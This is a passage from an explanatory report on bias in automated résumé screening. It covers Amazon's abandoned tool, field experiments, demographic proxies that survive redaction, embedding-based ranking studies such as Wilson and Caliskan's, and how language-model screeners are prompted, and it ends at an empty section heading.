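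Besides being biased, the tool returned results almost at random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. There is no public evidence that any particular applicant missed out on a job because of the tool. Amazon did not publish the models, so nobody outside the company can say how large the penalties were.

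How data mostly about men affect a model's treatment of women depends on what the model is trained to do. People often cite the Amazon case as proof that such data produce a model biased against women. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that software looking for résumés similar to those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That holds if the software rewards resemblance, and the plaintiffs suing Workday make a related claim about its tools. But a model trained to separate successful from unsuccessful applicants has reason to penalise the word "women's" only if applicants who used it did worse than similar applicants who didn't, however few used it. Dastin's article doesn't say which outcome Amazon's models predicted, so we can't tell from it which mechanism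 was at work.

### Cowgill's experiment with machine-selected candidates

The model in Cowgill's study had the same weakness as the worked example. It was trained to predict who received an offer, so everyone the recruiters had turned away counted as a failure, but it still appears to have chosen candidates better than the recruiters did.

The company used it to score about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs over roughly a year. The model gave about 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. Each of them was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment. Human screening gave interviews to about half of these applicants, and the automatic invitations added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected.

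These extra candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. Compared with candidates whom both the model and the screeners would have picked, they were 14% more likely to receive an offer and more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Cowgill reports that the gains came from less conventional candidates, including people without referrals, experience or elite degrees, and that the model increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

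His explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two candidates for one interview, and the candidate from the disfavoured group would pass 60% of the time and the other 30%. If the recruiter's moods lead him to pick the disfavoured candidate in 40% of cases, 0.4 × 60% = 24% of disfavoured candidates and 0.6 × 30% = 18% of favoured ones get offers. A model trained on these outcomes ranks the stronger candidate first every time. If he picks the disfavoured candidate in only 20% of cases, the figures are 12% and 24%, and the model always picks the weaker candidate. This is worse than the recruiter, who picked the stronger one a fifth of the time.

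By the same arithmetic, if both candidates are equally good, the model copies any bias, however small, as in the example with the 0.7 ratio. Recruiters' inconsistency helps only when the group they disfavour is stronger by a large enough margin. Cowgill shows that if the interviewers' grading is too biased, no amount of inconsistency in the screening will correct the model.

Because the experiment used random assignment, it is good evidence that the model found capable people whom the screeners missed. Its evidence on discrimination is much weaker. The 2020 draft leaves some comparison figures blank, and its sections on group differences and the role of inconsistency have headings but no text. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 does not list the paper among his selected publications, work under review or work in progress. The model is also about a decade old and far simpler than current ones. A newer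 field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than recruiters did, but the AI assessed interviews, not résumés.

### A model that also tries unfamiliar profiles

A model that picks only applicants who resemble past successes produces little data on how other applicants would have done. Li and colleagues (2026) tested a solution on 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019, comparing the company's recruiters with two models. The conventional model was trained only on applicants who had been interviewed, and it predicted who would be hired if interviewed. The exploring model made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants each have an estimated 20% chance of being hired if interviewed, but the data contain hundreds of people like the first and only five like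 the second, the second gets the higher score.

Both models were trained on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then chose as many of the later applicants as the recruiters had, updating after every 100 applicants.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
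| Hired if interviewed | n/a | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar people who did. The estimates would be too high if screeners had rejected people for weaknesses that the data don't show. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants at random to strict and lenient screeners. The applicants strict screeners chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient screeners chose, which suggests that screeners had little ability to spot such weaknesses.

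The conventional model was therefore much better than the recruiters by the company's own measure, and it still cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates by more than half. It also avoided the labels that Rambachan and Roth warn about. Their reversal depends on recruiters having useful information that isn't in the data, and these recruiters apparently had none. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 9% of interviews but under 5% of hires, so those who reached an interview were hired about half as often as everyone else. Biased interviewers or differences in qualifications could have caused that gap. The study can't be used to separate the two explanations because it measures quality by the company's hiring decisions.

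Li and colleagues also simulated a change in the applicant pool, in which Black applicants steadily improved until every one of them would have been hired. The exploring model soon selected many more of them. The conventional model took much longer because it had selected so few that it had little data on their success.

Nobody ran either model on live applications, and the results come from one company and predate today's language models. The exploring model also created a new disparity. Asian applicants were 58% of the pool but 43% of its choices, so their selection rate was about 0.4 times that of Black and Hispanic applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. The model used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which raises the question of disparate treatment. When Li and colleagues removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, close to their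 share of applicants, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The model still had possible proxies for race and ethnicity, such as the world region where an applicant had studied.

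## How a résumé without a name still shows gender, race, age and disability

The simplest defence against a biased score is to delete the name, photograph and contact details before the software reads the application. The software then can't use the name itself, but the rest of the résumé contains many proxies for gender, race, age and disability, and these can affect the score even if nobody intends them to.

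### Signals left after redaction

| Signal | Example | What it can reveal | Job-relevant information it may carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit words | "Women's chess club captain", "waitress" | Gender | Leadership, work experience |
| Colleges and associations | Howard University, an award for disabled students | Race, gender, disability | Education, achievement |
| Postcode | A district where most residents belong to one group | Race | Travel time to work |
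| Graduation year | Bachelor's degree, 1990 | Age | How recent the training is |
| Career gap | No job listed for 14 months | Motherhood, illness, disability | Possibly outdated skills |
| Occupation | Nursing, surgery | Gender | Type of experience |
| Writing style | "Collaboratively", "aggressively" | Gender | Writing ability, in some jobs |

Age is the hardest of these traits to hide. Someone who finished a bachelor's degree at 22 in 1990 is 58 in 2026. If the employer deletes the graduation year, the date of the first job still indicates nearly the same age. If it deletes every date, a phrase like "30 years of experience" still indicates the applicant's approximate age.

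Disability usually appears indirectly. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) signalled it through an award, a scholarship, a presentation and a student association, which together made up less than 7% of the résumé. A career gap can also point to disability, and the allegations against Workday involve medical leave.

Employment gaps can point to motherhood too. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research that found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning after a career break. It also asked ten language models whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. Despite these stated opinions, the same models might still give a lower score to a résumé with a gap.

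Some signals of gender are counterintuitive. In an interview for Emory Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), Prasanna Parasurama, who studies hiring algorithms, says that "married" and references to parenthood suggest the applicant is a man, probably because fatherhood helps a man's application and motherhood hurts a woman's. He also found that women are much less likely to give their address, so a missing address can also signal gender.

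### How a model uses a trait it never receives

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job and 30% of them are women. A certain phrase, such as the name of a women's professional network, appears on 8% of women's résumés and 0.2% of men's. That makes 240 women and 14 men with the phrase, so a résumé that contains it belongs to a woman with probability 240 ÷ 254, or 0.94. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages:

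P(woman | phrase) = (0.08 × 0.30) ÷ (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.002 × 0.70) = 0.024 ÷ 0.0254 = 0.94

Suppose all 10,000 are qualified and recruiters hire 50% of the men and 35% of the women, as in the earlier example of biased labels. The phrase itself doesn't affect the recruiters' decisions.

| | Women | Men | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 240 | 14 | 91 | 35.8% |
| Without the phrase | 2,760 | 6,986 | 4,459 | 45.8% |

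A model trained on these records has no field for gender, but it will fit the data better if it takes ten points off every résumé with the phrase. This requires only a correlation between the phrase and the outcome, not a concept of gender. The 14 men who used the phrase also lose ten points. The 2,760 women who didn't use it score 45.8%, well above the rate at which the recruiters hired women, because this model can't distinguish them from the men.

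### How weak signals add up

Most women's résumés contain no phrase as revealing as that one, but they do contain many words that women use slightly more or less often than men, and a model can add up the evidence from all of them.

Researchers usually use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well a classifier separates two groups. For gender, this is the chance that, given one randomly chosen résumé from a woman and one from a man, the classifier rates the woman's as more likely to be from a woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

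A word that appears on 30% of women's résumés and 20% of men's predicts gender barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. Ten such words together give an AUC of about 0.70, and a hundred give about 0.95, if each word appears independently of the others within each gender. On real résumés, the AUC rises more slowly because words overlap. For example, someone who lists ballet is also more likely to mention dance.

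*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, could guess gender and ethnicity from résumés without names. The researchers wrote synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and gender. Languages alone were enough for the model to guess ethnicity with an F1 score of about 0.97. For gender, the score was 0.47 with none of these details and stayed there when languages were added. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

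The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so real résumés would give weaker results.

### Guessing gender from real text

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early study, used 397,340 online biographies to train and test classifiers that predicted which of 28 occupations each person had. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would have started with a pool even more male than the profession.

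The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the classifiers. The gender gaps shrank with little change in overall accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Separate classifiers could still predict the person's gender from the cleaned text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, on a balanced sample where chance would give 50%. With the pronouns gone, the most complex occupation classifier also put more weight on the word "women".

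*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured how well a classifier could guess applicants' gender from their résumés as the researchers removed more and more of the text. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different jobs and skills, which would make gender easy to guess. To limit this, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same level of degree, the same broad field of study, similar skills and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés.

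| Text removed | Type of classifier | AUC | AUC among applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same as the row above | Neural network that reads words in context | 0.82 | 0.80 |
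| Also the 1,000 most predictive features | Neural network | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | Neural network | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive features | Neural network | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Without the pairing, the first figure would have been 0.88, so differences in occupation and skills added little among people all applying to IT firms. The more capable classifier recovered more than half of what the redaction had hidden. Some of its most predictive words were obvious, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women and "scout" for men. Others were ordinary adverbs, such as "carefully" and "collaboratively" for women and "technically" and "aggressively" for men.

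The last three rows probably make deletion look more effective than it was. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the extra features only from the test résumés and did not retrain the classifier, so it could not learn from what was left. An AUC of 0.54 shows that the old classifier no longer worked, but a retrained one might have done better.

### Résumés that language models write

When applicants write their résumés with AI, the wording can add a signal of gender that wasn't there before. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and paired each with 20 male and 20 female names. Several language models wrote a German résumé for each pairing. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms.

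A simple classifier could still identify which résumés a model had written for a woman, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. Since every name had been paired with the same 30 profiles, the gender difference must have come from how the models wrote.

Much of the gender difference in wording came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* for men, and this pattern was still visible after the researchers merged *Fachmann* and its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, into a single term. An applicant can reduce the risk that such wording reveals their gender by leaving their name out of the prompt.

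The same classifiers could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54. In the interview, Parasurama says that race is harder to predict than gender because the cues vary so much. The guesses in Singapore were near-perfect, but there the researchers had written a language associated with each ethnicity into the résumé. How easily ethnicity can be inferred depends heavily on the country and on what applicants list.

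### When the signal changes the score

Tan and colleagues also had 18 language models judge the Singapore résumés. In one test, a model compared each résumé with a version that had no personal details. In the other, it scored every résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. Chinese men did best, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last.

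Some of the added details could matter for a job. A robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. But the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested. No advertisement asked for a particular language, although an employer in Singapore might reasonably value Mandarin.

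A proxy can also work in a group's favour. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymous IT résumés, stating that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The prompts told the models not to discriminate and included a real company's description of its culture. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, with gaps in interview rates of up to 7.6 percentage points across this and a related test.

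The colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers tested whether race caused the gap. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the average difference between these numbers for Black and white people, and between those for men and women. They then shifted the numbers for every résumé to the midpoint of each difference, which largely removed the information about race and gender. The gap between the colleges fell, typically to below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and that this had affected their decisions. The models' explanations would not have revealed it, since in related tests with names they never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name had reversed the decision.

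Writing style can also affect the score. Chen and Xiao found that wording and polish changed small language models' decisions even when the qualifications were identical. They didn't link styles to groups of people, so their study doesn't show which groups are put at a disadvantage.

The effect of a trait may also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small open models, which rated how well a job suited a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. The candidates had the same qualifications, and their profiles stated their gender outright. Half of the 40 advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

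| | Agentic advertisement | Communal advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Women scored 0.13 points below men under agentic wording and 0.42 points above them under communal wording. The study describes women's lower score under agentic wording as a penalty, but most of the difference between the sexes was in women's favour. The wording clearly affected women's scores more than men's. The agentic advertisements were also for different jobs from the communal ones, such as sales strategist rather than patient care coordinator. When the researchers hid the job titles, the effect of the wording on women's scores was still 0.69 points.

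A second experiment kept the job titles the same but replaced language that welcomed diversity with phrases such as "polished professional style". Black candidates' average score fell from 8.45 to 6.25 and white candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16, leaving the two groups almost level. To test whether the race label mattered, the researchers had the model play a job seeker and rate its own interest. The change in wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated, 0.68 when the label was white and 1.60 when it was Black, so the label accounted for the extra drop.

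The profiles in these experiments stated gender and race, so the results don't show what happens when a model has to infer them. Stated labels probably produce larger effects than inferred ones. Still, an employer that tests a proxy with one job advertisement may get a different result with the next.

### Checking what the scorer can detect

An employer can test whether its redacted résumés still reveal a trait by training a separate classifier to predict that trait from them. The classifier must receive the same input as the scorer. If the scorer gets the parser's fields, a test on the original PDF won't show what those fields reveal. The employer also needs to know which group each applicant in the test belongs to, ideally from a voluntary questionnaire that it keeps away from the scorer.

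Whoever tests the redaction should train the classifier on some applicants and measure its AUC on others. They should do this separately for each job, because a classifier trained across jobs may do little more than tell nurses from engineers. The classifier should also be at least as capable as the scorer, because a weak one can miss a signal that the scorer picks up, as the rise from 0.75 to 0.82 on the IT résumés shows. The tester has to retrain the classifier after each change to the redaction.

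A high AUC doesn't prove discrimination, because the scorer may give the detectable information no weight. Leininger and colleagues call such information a prerequisite for bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues found occupations in which their classifier put weight on the word "women" but there was little or no gap between the sexes. To find out whether a signal matters, the employer has to change it, for example by replacing "women's chess club" with "chess club", and see whether the score moves.

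A low AUC doesn't rule out discrimination either. A résumé containing the phrase in the Bayes example has a 0.94 probability of being a woman's, but a classifier that used only this phrase would have an AUC of 0.54, because 92% of women don't use it. The AUC would look harmless even though 240 women lost ten points each. The employer should therefore also check the résumés for which the classifier's predictions have the highest probabilities, and the words that produce those predictions.

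### Removing proxies or keeping them

In principle, the solution is to remove whatever is irrelevant to the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by dividing résumé attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones, with no overlap. A valid screener prefers a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more, and it treats two candidates with the same relevant attributes as equal. The paper calls this an idealised case. Proxies are difficult because many carry both relevant and irrelevant information. A degree from Howard University, for example, is evidence of education as well as of race.

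The case for removal is strongest for items that have little to do with the work, such as marital status, most hobbies and the home address, because a model can't misuse information it doesn't have. Removal may also reduce accuracy only slightly. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants got a callback, and they could lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.70 before the callback predictions got worse. But they measured accuracy by agreement with the recruiters' past decisions, so the result doesn't show whether the model still identifies good workers.

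The main argument for keeping proxies is that deleting them can hurt the people it should protect. An applicant with a leadership award from a disability organisation loses evidence of leadership if the software deletes the award, while other applicants keep theirs. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* points out that deleting only the word "disability" may make the award look more prestigious, because more people could have competed for a general leadership award. Removing the words "parental leave" but not the dates turns an explained gap into an unexplained one. Parasurama argues that employers can't blind an algorithm to gender and should instead use demographic data to monitor its results.

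Sometimes the software can keep the job-relevant part of a résumé item and drop the part that reveals a protected trait. If a payroll job requires two years of experience, the scorer can receive "meets the requirement" instead of "31 years", which hides the applicant's age. This works only if experience beyond the requirement doesn't matter. For a senior post, the difference between five years and twenty may matter, and giving the scorer that information also gives it a good indication of age.

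To decide whether to remove an item from résumés, an employer can check whether it predicts good work within each group. In the Bayes example, the recruiters hired 35% of women with the phrase and 35% of women without it. The phrase predicted the outcome only because it separated women from men, so removing it would lose no useful information. If applicants with a certain certificate do better work than those without it, both among women and among men, the certificate helps predict performance even if more men have it. This check requires a fair measure of performance for enough people in each group. Few employers have one, because they can rate only the people they hired.

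## Scoring by text similarity

Software can also score applications by measuring how closely each résumé resembles the job posting, without learning from past hiring decisions. Such a score can't copy recruiters' past choices, but an applicant's name can still change it because of what the software has learned about language from other text.

### From keywords to embeddings

The oldest method looks for exact words. A recruiter searches for "payroll" and "reconciliation", and the system returns every résumé that contains both, in no particular order.

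The system ranks the results by weighted word counts. A word adds more to a résumé's score the more often it appears there, and less the more common it is among all résumés. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 résumés contain "experience" and 10 contain "garnishment", the payroll term for deducting a debt from wages. A standard weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of résumés divided by the number that contain the word. That is 0.05 for "experience" and 4.6 for "garnishment", so one mention of the rare word counts as much as about 90 mentions of the common one. BM25, a widely used formula of this kind, also adjusts for document length.

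Both methods still fail when the wording differs. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a job that asks for "street lighting maintenance" and a candidate who has installed "public lighting networks". Embeddings solve this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The system embeds every résumé once and stores the result. For each new job, it only has to embed the posting and find the nearest résumés, which is fast even with millions of them.

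Embeddings, by contrast, can give too little weight to a short exact term, such as the code for a driving licence or welding certificate, even when the job legally requires that qualification. Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, therefore combine an embedding search with BM25.

### Cosine similarity and the ranked list

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. For a résumé *r* and a job *d*:

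cos(r, d) = (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ) ÷ (|r| × |d|)

Here |r| is the square root of the sum of the squares of r's numbers, and |d| is calculated the same way for the job. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect of a name. Suppose the job description's embedding is (1, 0.2). The same résumé's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) under one name and (0.9, 0.4) under another.

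- First name: (1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (√1.04 × √0.85) = 0.94 ÷ 0.940 = 1.000
- Second name: (1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (√1.04 × √0.97) = 0.98 ÷ 1.004 = 0.976

The system sorts applicants by this number, so the harm depends on how many others score between the two versions of the résumé. If 120 applicants score between 0.976 and 1.000, the résumé drops from first place to 121st under the second name, and the invented employer, which has 100 interview places, would never see it.

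Combining keyword and embedding searches reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a résumé 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list and adds the results. Résumé A, tenth on both lists, gets 0.0286 and ranks above résumé B, which is first by keywords and 40th by embedding and gets 0.0264. If a different name drops résumé A to 40th on the embedding list, its total falls to 0.0243 and it ranks below résumé B.

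### How a name affects an embedding

An embedding model usually begins as a language model, trained on a huge collection of text to predict missing or following words. It learns to assign similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. If "John" appears near "director" more often than "Latisha" does in that text, a résumé headed "John" may score as slightly more similar to a posting for a director than one headed "Latisha", even if nobody has ever compared the two as applicants.

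Developers then usually train the model further on pairs of matching texts, so that it scores each pair as more similar and other texts as less similar. Past hiring decisions can again influence the model at this stage, because a developer may count a résumé as a match if the applicant advanced in the applicant tracking system. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a matcher trained on accepted and rejected résumés, 72% of them from men. Adding gender to the training résumés widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or by about 6% when the developers used harder non-matching examples. Gender was available for only about 15% of the résumés.

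The training method may matter too. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, measured whether models placed stereotyped sentences about professions closer to their context than sentences that contradicted the stereotype. One model showed no significant difference until it was further trained to imitate another model's output. The same training seemed to move men's and women's biographies further apart in the embedding space, but that result was unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the space. The study did not measure rankings.

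Embeddings hold a lot of information about gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on synthetic applicant profiles, half of them women's. A classifier identified gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of the profiles when the biographies included names and pronouns, and for 75% to 80% after the researchers removed explicit gender words, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

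### Wilson and Caliskan's experiment

The best-known test of whether such information changes a ranking is Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. It used three open embedding models: E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on the language model Mistral-7B, and in April 2024 they were the best open models of their size at finding relevant documents.

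Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, human resources workers, accountants and auditors, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers, and sales workers. At the top of each résumé they put a first name and the surname Williams, which about equal numbers of Black and white Americans have. The main tests used 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They used another 40 white names in a check on name frequency.

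The researchers paired every résumé with every job in its occupation, which gave 39,814 combinations, or nearly 3.2 million once each was repeated with 80 names. For each job, they selected the 10% of named résumés with the highest cosine similarity. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differed by more than chance would explain. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison between groups took 27 tests.

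| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

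Black men did worst by a wide margin, which the separate results for race and gender did not show. White men had no general advantage over white women, while Black women beat Black men in two-thirds of the tests. The results did not follow the demographics of each occupation. For example, women's names did better than men's for engineering jobs, although women hold only 15% of them. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as a default, rather than matching each group to the jobs it typically holds.

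The published race figures contain a small error. Of the 27 tests, 85.1% is 23, but neither 8.6% nor 6.3% gives a whole number. The other four tests can't change the overall pattern.

### How much the 85.1% figure shows

The 85.1% is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) blur this distinction in their own summary in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, where they write that résumés with Black men's names were selected 0% of the time compared with white men's. In fact, résumés with Black men's names were selected less often in all 27 tests, which could happen even if they made up 47% of the selected résumés each time.

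With so much data, a very small difference can be statistically significant. Each test apparently combined all the jobs in an occupation. For accountants, that means 99 jobs with 1,064 selected résumés each, or about 105,000 selections. A split of 50.4% to 49.6% would then count as significant, although its impact ratio is 0.98. The selections also aren't independent, because the same 40 names represent each race throughout, so a few unusual names could affect thousands of selections. An early version of Yadav's analysis had a similar problem. It treated millions of overlapping comparisons as independent and gave a p-value of almost zero for a difference in similarity of 0.0046.

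In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied Wilson and Caliskan's measure to other models and found that the results depend strongly on whether job postings are pooled. When they tested each posting separately, an average of 3.7% of the tests showed a significant difference between groups, compared with 30.7% when they pooled the postings for each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the measure, not to a change in the groups' shares.

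The choice of names matters even more. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the United States. They then repeated the test with equally common names. They also tested résumés cut down to a name and a job title.

| Race comparison | White names favoured | Black names favoured | No significant difference |
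|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Equally common names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

When the names were equally common, the result reversed, so the main test can't separate the effect of race from the effect of a familiar name. Its choice of names is still defensible, since rarer names would put Black applicants at a disadvantage in practice too. But the adjustment for how common names are is rough, because the count for "May", one of the white women's names, includes the month, and the text collection is only a stand-in for Mistral's unpublished training data.

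Shortening the résumés made the name a larger part of the text and increased its influence on selection, though not always in favour of the same group. Gaps in selection rates grew, and the share of gender tests showing a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%, entirely because women's names were favoured more often.

The experiment also tested open models instead of the vendor products employers use, such as Workday's Candidate Skills Match. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) attributes this to a lack of access to proprietary systems. A vendor may train its model differently, add keyword search or leave the name out of the text it embeds. The study is good evidence that a name alone can shift an embedding-based ranking, but it doesn't show how large the shift is in a particular product, or in which direction.

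### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that names can change rankings, but the favoured group varies. Seshadri and colleagues tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, using synthetic and real résumés and 100 names per group. With Cohere's model, white women were the most selected group 48% of the time and Black men 4%. With Mistral's, white men were selected most 73% of the time and white women 5%. An employer that changes its embedding model may change which applicants it disadvantages.

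The researchers also took résumés from the top five for a job and changed the name to one associated with another race or gender. On average, 46% of these résumés fell out of the top five. Changing to another name from the same group had a similar effect, so general instability caused much of this movement. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of the top five, and a parser can easily make that change when it extracts text from a PDF.

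With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of résumés from the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's. Instability alone should affect both directions about equally, so it does not fully explain these differences. Anyone testing a matcher should therefore swap names within groups as well as between them, and compare both directions.

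Grammatical gender can also affect the scores. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 open models for the freelance marketplace Malt. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of synthetic profiles, without changing names or qualifications. In English and Dutch, the top ten stayed the same with every model. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often show gender, the rankings changed a lot. With E5 base, an older model, French profiles moved by an average of 525 places out of about 4,000, almost always in favour of the masculine version.

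Most of those shifts happened far below the places a recruiter would look, but the top ten changed too. When at least one version of a profile reached E5 base's French top ten, both versions did in only 20% of cases. Arctic Embed v2, the most accurate model for detailed project descriptions, had little overall preference for either gender. Its rankings still moved by more than 100 places on average in the three languages, so individuals could still lose out.

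Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at ManpowerGroup report the mildest results in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They used a specially trained embedding model to rank 100 synthetic candidates for five jobs, then produced nine variants of the candidates with signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. For every variant, changes in the scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the study's tolerance, although a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. The test was small and did not cover race, and the researchers' employer sells recruitment services.

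## Asking a language model to judge applicants

A language model screener can follow an instruction such as "payroll experience is essential, a degree is not" and give reasons for its judgments, which an embedding search can't do. The employer decides what to tell the model and what form the answer should take, and these choices affect who gets through.

### What the model receives

The prompt usually contains instructions, the job description and the résumé. For the payroll clerk, the instructions might be to act as a recruiter, use only evidence in the résumé, and return a score from 0 to 100 with a short reason. A general-purpose model has not been trained on the employer's past decisions, so its score depends on the prompt and on what it learned from other text.

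In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) used a prompt like one a hiring manager might type into a chatbot. He told the model to act as "a recruiter with 20+ years of experience" and rate the applicant from 1 to 100, giving the score before the justification. The order matters because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and, unless it reasons before answering, produces the score before any of the reasons.

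Commercial screeners work in a similar way. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, the software anonymises the résumé and sends it to a language model with the job description. It tells the model to act as a recruiter and to disregard age, race, gender and disability. Greenhouse, which also sells an applicant tracking system, uses OpenAI's technology to compare résumés with criteria the employer has defined and weighted.

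Workday (2026) announced in August that a language model would check each qualification and assign the grade in its HiredScore Spotlight product. The model reads the parsed résumé, including any errors the parser made. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a narrower role, in which the model only extracts skills and a fixed formula calculates the match. The formula always gives the same result for the same skills, but the model may extract the wrong ones.

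### Six forms of answer

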